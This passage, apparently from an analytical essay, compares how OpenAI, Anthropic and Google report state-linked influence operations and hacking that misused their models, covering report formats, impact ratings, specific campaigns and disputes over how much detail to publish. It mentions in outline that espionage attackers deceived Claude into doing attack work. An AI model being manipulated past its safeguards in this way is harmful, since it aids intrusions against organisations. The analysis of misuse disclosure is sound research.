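OpenAI's headings for influence operations also kept changing, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October). According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), the October ratings were the company's first for campaigns it considered high-impact.

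| OpenAI's report | Headings for influence operations | Breakout ratings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Actor, Behavior, Content, Impact assessment | 1 and 2 |
| October 2025 ("Stop News" case) | Actor, Behavior, Completions, Impact | 2 |
| June 2026 | Actor, Behavior, Platform operations, Impact | 1 |
| August 2026 | Actor, AI activity, Non-AI activity, Impact | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Actor, Impact, and others that vary by case, such as "Planting articles" | 5 and 4 |

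AI labs have kept only the beginning and the end of the platforms' takedown report format. The August report's separation of AI from non-AI activity is arguably an improvement, because it shows how little of that operation depended on ChatGPT. The operators used the model mainly to promote a supposed think tank, and they had copied many of the articles on the think tank's website from elsewhere.

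OpenAI's reports no longer include tables of indicators. The contents page of the February 2026 report lists no appendix for them, and the June and August reports have none. The omission matters more in the June report, which describes groups of accounts on X mainly through screenshots and a few hashtags, so a researcher would have to piece the network together from those. The August report names the think tank and some of its Telegram channels and links to pages on its site, so anyone could start investigating.

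### The other ancestor

AI labs may instead have taken much of this from cybersecurity companies, which were exposing state-backed operators before Facebook was. In 2013, Mandiant published a report on a Chinese military hacking unit, along with more than 3,000 threat indicators.

OpenAI's series also began with hackers. In February 2024, three months before the report on influence operations, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups tied to governments, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, research and debugging code. In its own write-up, Microsoft used its code names for the groups and sorted their uses of AI into categories modeled on MITRE ATT&CK, the security industry's standard catalog of hacking techniques. Nimmo and colleagues were counting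 from this announcement when they wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI had become the first AI lab to publish such reports a year earlier.

Google's reporting on its Gemini models has a similar background. Google bought the cybersecurity firm Mandiant in 2022, and in January 2025 its threat intelligence group published a report on how state-backed hackers and influence operators were using Gemini. The report covered the hackers and the influence operators separately and sorted each by country.

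Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also reports influence operations alongside other kinds of misuse. Its March 2025 report described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media personas for paying clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and chose when each persona should comment, like or share. The report's other cases concerned security cameras, fake job offers and malware. OpenAI had already banned the people behind the influence service and written about them in October 2024, as Nimmo recounted in the OpenAI conversation. The operators' social media accounts then went silent for about ten weeks before resuming with material from another source.

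Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers influence operations and six other areas of harm: hacking, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means training a model on Claude's outputs without permission. The report includes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that OpenAI's similar reports lack them. Martin's article is about hacking, where such traces are more useful than in influence operations because a security team can automatically block a malicious domain but not a political argument.

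Cybersecurity therefore explains when OpenAI's series began, why its scope widened and why Anthropic publishes indicators. But the headings and ratings of May 2024 came from people who had studied influence operations on social media. The two traditions were never entirely separate. Facebook's 2017 white paper came from its security team, and Eric Hutchins, Nimmo's co-author on the Online Operations Kill Chain, had helped write the 2011 Lockheed Martin paper that brought the kill chain concept into computer security.

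The AI labs also did not adopt Meta's aim of reporting every CIB network it removes. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it was describing only some of its investigations, and Anthropic chose to describe the "most notable and novel" activity it had found. Martin observed that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The number of published cases therefore measures misuse no better than the platforms' takedown counts measured influence operations.

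The labs also publish irregularly. In 2024 OpenAI promised only to report "periodically", and by October 2026 it had published at least ten reports. Anthropic published three in 2025 and then nothing comparable until September 2026. That report covers activity disrupted as early as December 2025, so its oldest cases may have waited nine months to be published, longer than the delays that had developed in Meta's reports.

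## What the labs' own cases show about disclosure

Anthropic points out in its September 2026 report that an AI lab may see an influence operation before any social media platform does. A platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas a lab may see people using its chatbot to choose targets, write the material and organize the staff. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can't follow an operation once it goes live.

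### Plans without an audience

Some of what the labs see has no counterpart in a platform's takedown report. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude draft contracts that required a radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had it score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. In Bangladesh, someone who used Claude to mass-produce false stories favoring the Awami League party wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A platform that saw only the resulting videos would have had to infer the intent to deceive.

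The labs know much less about what this work achieved. The builders of an election-manipulation service for Malaysia had a dashboard that showed millions of likes and views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. In another case, an operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's summary of trends describes such testimony as "delivered" in a live session, but in the case study the company wrote only that this was the goal and that it could not confirm whether the testimony had reached its intended audience. The discrepancy may be an editing error, which is easy to make when a company can see the finished draft but not the session.

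### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI got an unusually close view of one operation through a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the user asked for help in mid-October 2025 with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and efforts to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that followed most of the plan and had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

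OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the status report meaning "right-wing symbiont" and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. The user had recorded that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so the investigators had probably found only what was left.

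The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on it. One draft claimed that 300 people did this work in the user's province. Another update reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3 percent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. A monthly report described experiments with open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

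The user was probably writing for superiors and so had a reason to exaggerate, as the Social Design Agency did with its client. The engagement figures are easier to believe because they are unimpressive, although the user may have thought 150 popular posts a good result. OpenAI matched several other claims to public evidence. For instance, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claims that operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident or forged papers from an American county court. Its broader account of Chinese law enforcement also draws on earlier US charges and on Meta's attribution of Spamouflage, but the staffing figures come only from this user.

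The operations may have done harm despite their low engagement. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against the X account of another dissident, Hui Bo, and that X had restricted it as a result. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, the account was restricted, but OpenAI could not establish why. The Breakout Scale suits such harassment as poorly as it suits fraud, because harassment can succeed by silencing one person.

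The case offers little evidence that disclosure deters operators. The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and its name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed and linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. This suggests that people in the same organization were still running operations more than a year later, and that at least one of them was willing to put internal reports into OpenAI's own product. Either they had not read OpenAI's report or it had not deterred them. The case does not show that the site survived exposure, because the user may have been recounting old work.

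After the refusal, the operators seem to have continued the work by other means. OpenAI did not establish whether they used another model or did the planning themselves. They could have done it themselves, since the user's request already set out the plan's six main elements. If they had used a locally run model from the start, no AI company could have read the prompts or banned the user.

### Six posts from one prompt

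OpenAI's "Fish Food" case helps explain why so much of this material finds no audience. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven short posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Because AI had written all six, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference.

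That reading is sensible, but the sample is very small. The posts were not identical, and OpenAI gave follower counts only for the two extremes. Still, Anthropic's cases support the same reading. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles it identified drew little response. But the operator in the Central African Republic had a radio station, and Anthropic put that operation in Category 4.

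If distribution matters this much, the most useful thing a lab can disclose is where the text went. Banning the Fish Food user took away a writing tool, but the user's account on X still had its 600,000 followers, and only X could act against the account.

### OpenAI as investigator and target

By June 2026, local opposition to data centers had become a serious problem for the AI industry. A Gallup poll had found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building them in their communities. On 5 June, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups thought China was behind a barrage of hostile messages from bots. Opponents of the data centers replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman.

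Five days later, OpenAI published its report on two Chinese campaigns. In one, users who probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients generated comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. In the other, users produced cartoons attacking President Trump's tariffs. OpenAI connected the tariff campaign to a group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. It had not found that ChatGPT wrote those claims, and based the connection on the accounts' behavior. For example, the X accounts reposted material from the tariff campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. X had apparently suspended the accounts involved in that episode on its own initiative. The suspensions support OpenAI's view that the accounts were fake, but not its view that they were Chinese.

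OpenAI was thus the investigator, the publisher and one of the targets. It also had a commercial interest in the debate about data centers. That October, Cawley (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* that the group's first job was to stop states from blocking data centers.

Critics saw the problem at once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called OpenAI's findings a "considerable boon" for Republicans who blamed foreigners for opposition to data centers, and a convenient story for AI developers. TechSpot objected to OpenAI's description of accounts as "claiming" that data centers raised electricity prices, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267 percent nearby. The wording was careless, but OpenAI did not call the claim false. It acknowledged that the concerns already existed and that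 the operators had linked to legitimate news stories.

OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the Chinese operators had succeeded in interfering in it. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, also quoted Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University. Linvill said of his group's search for Chinese activity on data centers that they "haven't found much". OpenAI (2026) scheduled a public discussion for 25 June, where attendees could question Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang.

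Nimmo's answer addresses the charge of exaggeration, and the Category 1 rating supports him, since a company trying to blame China for local opposition would hardly have chosen that rating. But his answer does not explain why OpenAI gave two failed campaigns their own report, when in February it had covered Fish Food, a Category 3 operation, as one of seven cases. In the June report, OpenAI also promotes "democratic AI" and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", which is the language of a policy campaign. By Thomas Rid's standard that publicity should match the weight of an operation, OpenAI gave these campaigns too much publicity.

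Other people then dropped OpenAI's caveats. The findings did not support the headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). In *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited the campaigns as evidence that some nations use deception to stop their rivals from building AI. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, dismissed the operations as "ineffective bot farms" and complained that headlines implied far more than anyone knew. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, explained that others can dismiss protesters' dissent more easily once someone ties it to foreign influence. He was writing mainly about a similar analysis by the security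 company Alethea, but his point also applies here.

OpenAI could have reduced the conflict of interest by letting a group such as Linvill's check the Chinese attribution and the low rating before publication.

### How much detail to publish

The sharpest dispute over detail concerned hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a group that the company believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to do much of the work of attacking about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

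Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise, described only off-the-shelf techniques and left outsiders little to check. A consultant quoted in The Stack summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". Another critic, who goes by djnn, asked how defenders were supposed to recognize the attack on their own networks. The Stack pointed out that a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included indicators in its report on a different hacking group that apparently used language models. A milder view in SC Media was that the technical details helped defenders think about future threats, but the claims still needed independent verification.

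Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Nobody can test that claim about motive from the report, and LeCun's employer released open models in competition with Anthropic. The missing indicators are easier to judge. Anthropic wrote that the attackers used open-source tools but did not name any, and it is hard to see what harm naming them would have done.

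Ten months later, Anthropic was publishing far more detail. For the French agency's network, it printed a sample of the fake sites and an identifier that tied them all to one account, and offered a full list separately. It also named the agency and an Istanbul company that it linked to the Malaysian operation. Naming a company lets journalists investigate it and lets the company dispute the charge. The change answers much of the critics' complaint, though Anthropic did not present it as a reply to them.

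Labs also have to consider whether a detailed report will instruct imitators. This is a good reason to withhold working prompts or precise instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, which could help attackers as well as defenders. But domains and account names help defenders find one operation and are of little use to anyone planning another, so the risk of imitation is a poor reason to withhold them. By this standard, Anthropic had its priorities backward in its November report, which explained in outline how the attackers had organized their work and deceived Claude but omitted the traces they had left on victims' networks.

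In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the method it had documented in November had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic pointed to free attack software that does much of the same job, though the spread would also be expected if attackers had learned from the report. Beaumont's criticism counts against that second explanation, because if the techniques were already readily available, hackers had little to learn from reading about them.

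The same report suggests that indicators may now lose their value faster. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild the malware if so. Labs that want their indicators to be useful therefore need to share them quickly, at least with other companies, instead of saving them for a report months later.

### Whether operators read the reports

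Neither OpenAI's reports of February and June 2026 nor Anthropic's nine influence cases from September describe an operator who changed their methods in response to a lab's report. Several operators tried to remove the telltale signs of AI writing from their texts, but they could have learned about those signs from newspapers rather than lab reports. The Chinese contractors in the data center case had studied how Facebook recommends posts and detects coordinated accounts. OpenAI's summary suggests that they learned this from the platform itself and does not mention takedown reports.

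There is better evidence that operators come back after a ban. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about people who had returned to ChatGPT, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who was using Claude to write tweets in batches of 50, many of them praising Kenya's energy minister. The companies did not need a public report to share this information.

The labs are badly placed to notice an operator who does learn from their reports. An operator who wants to reach people on Facebook has to use Facebook, so Meta gets another chance to catch the next network, but the posts themselves can be written anywhere. Every misuse report shows readers that the lab can inspect what its users type, and a careful operator might respond by switching to a model on a private computer, which would look the same to the lab as if the operator had given up.

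As of June 2026, at least some operators had not switched to locally run Chinese models. OpenAI found it ironic that the Chinese campaigns had used American AI to attack American AI, especially since the law enforcement user had described a preference for the local models. OpenAI could not say why the campaigns had used American AI.
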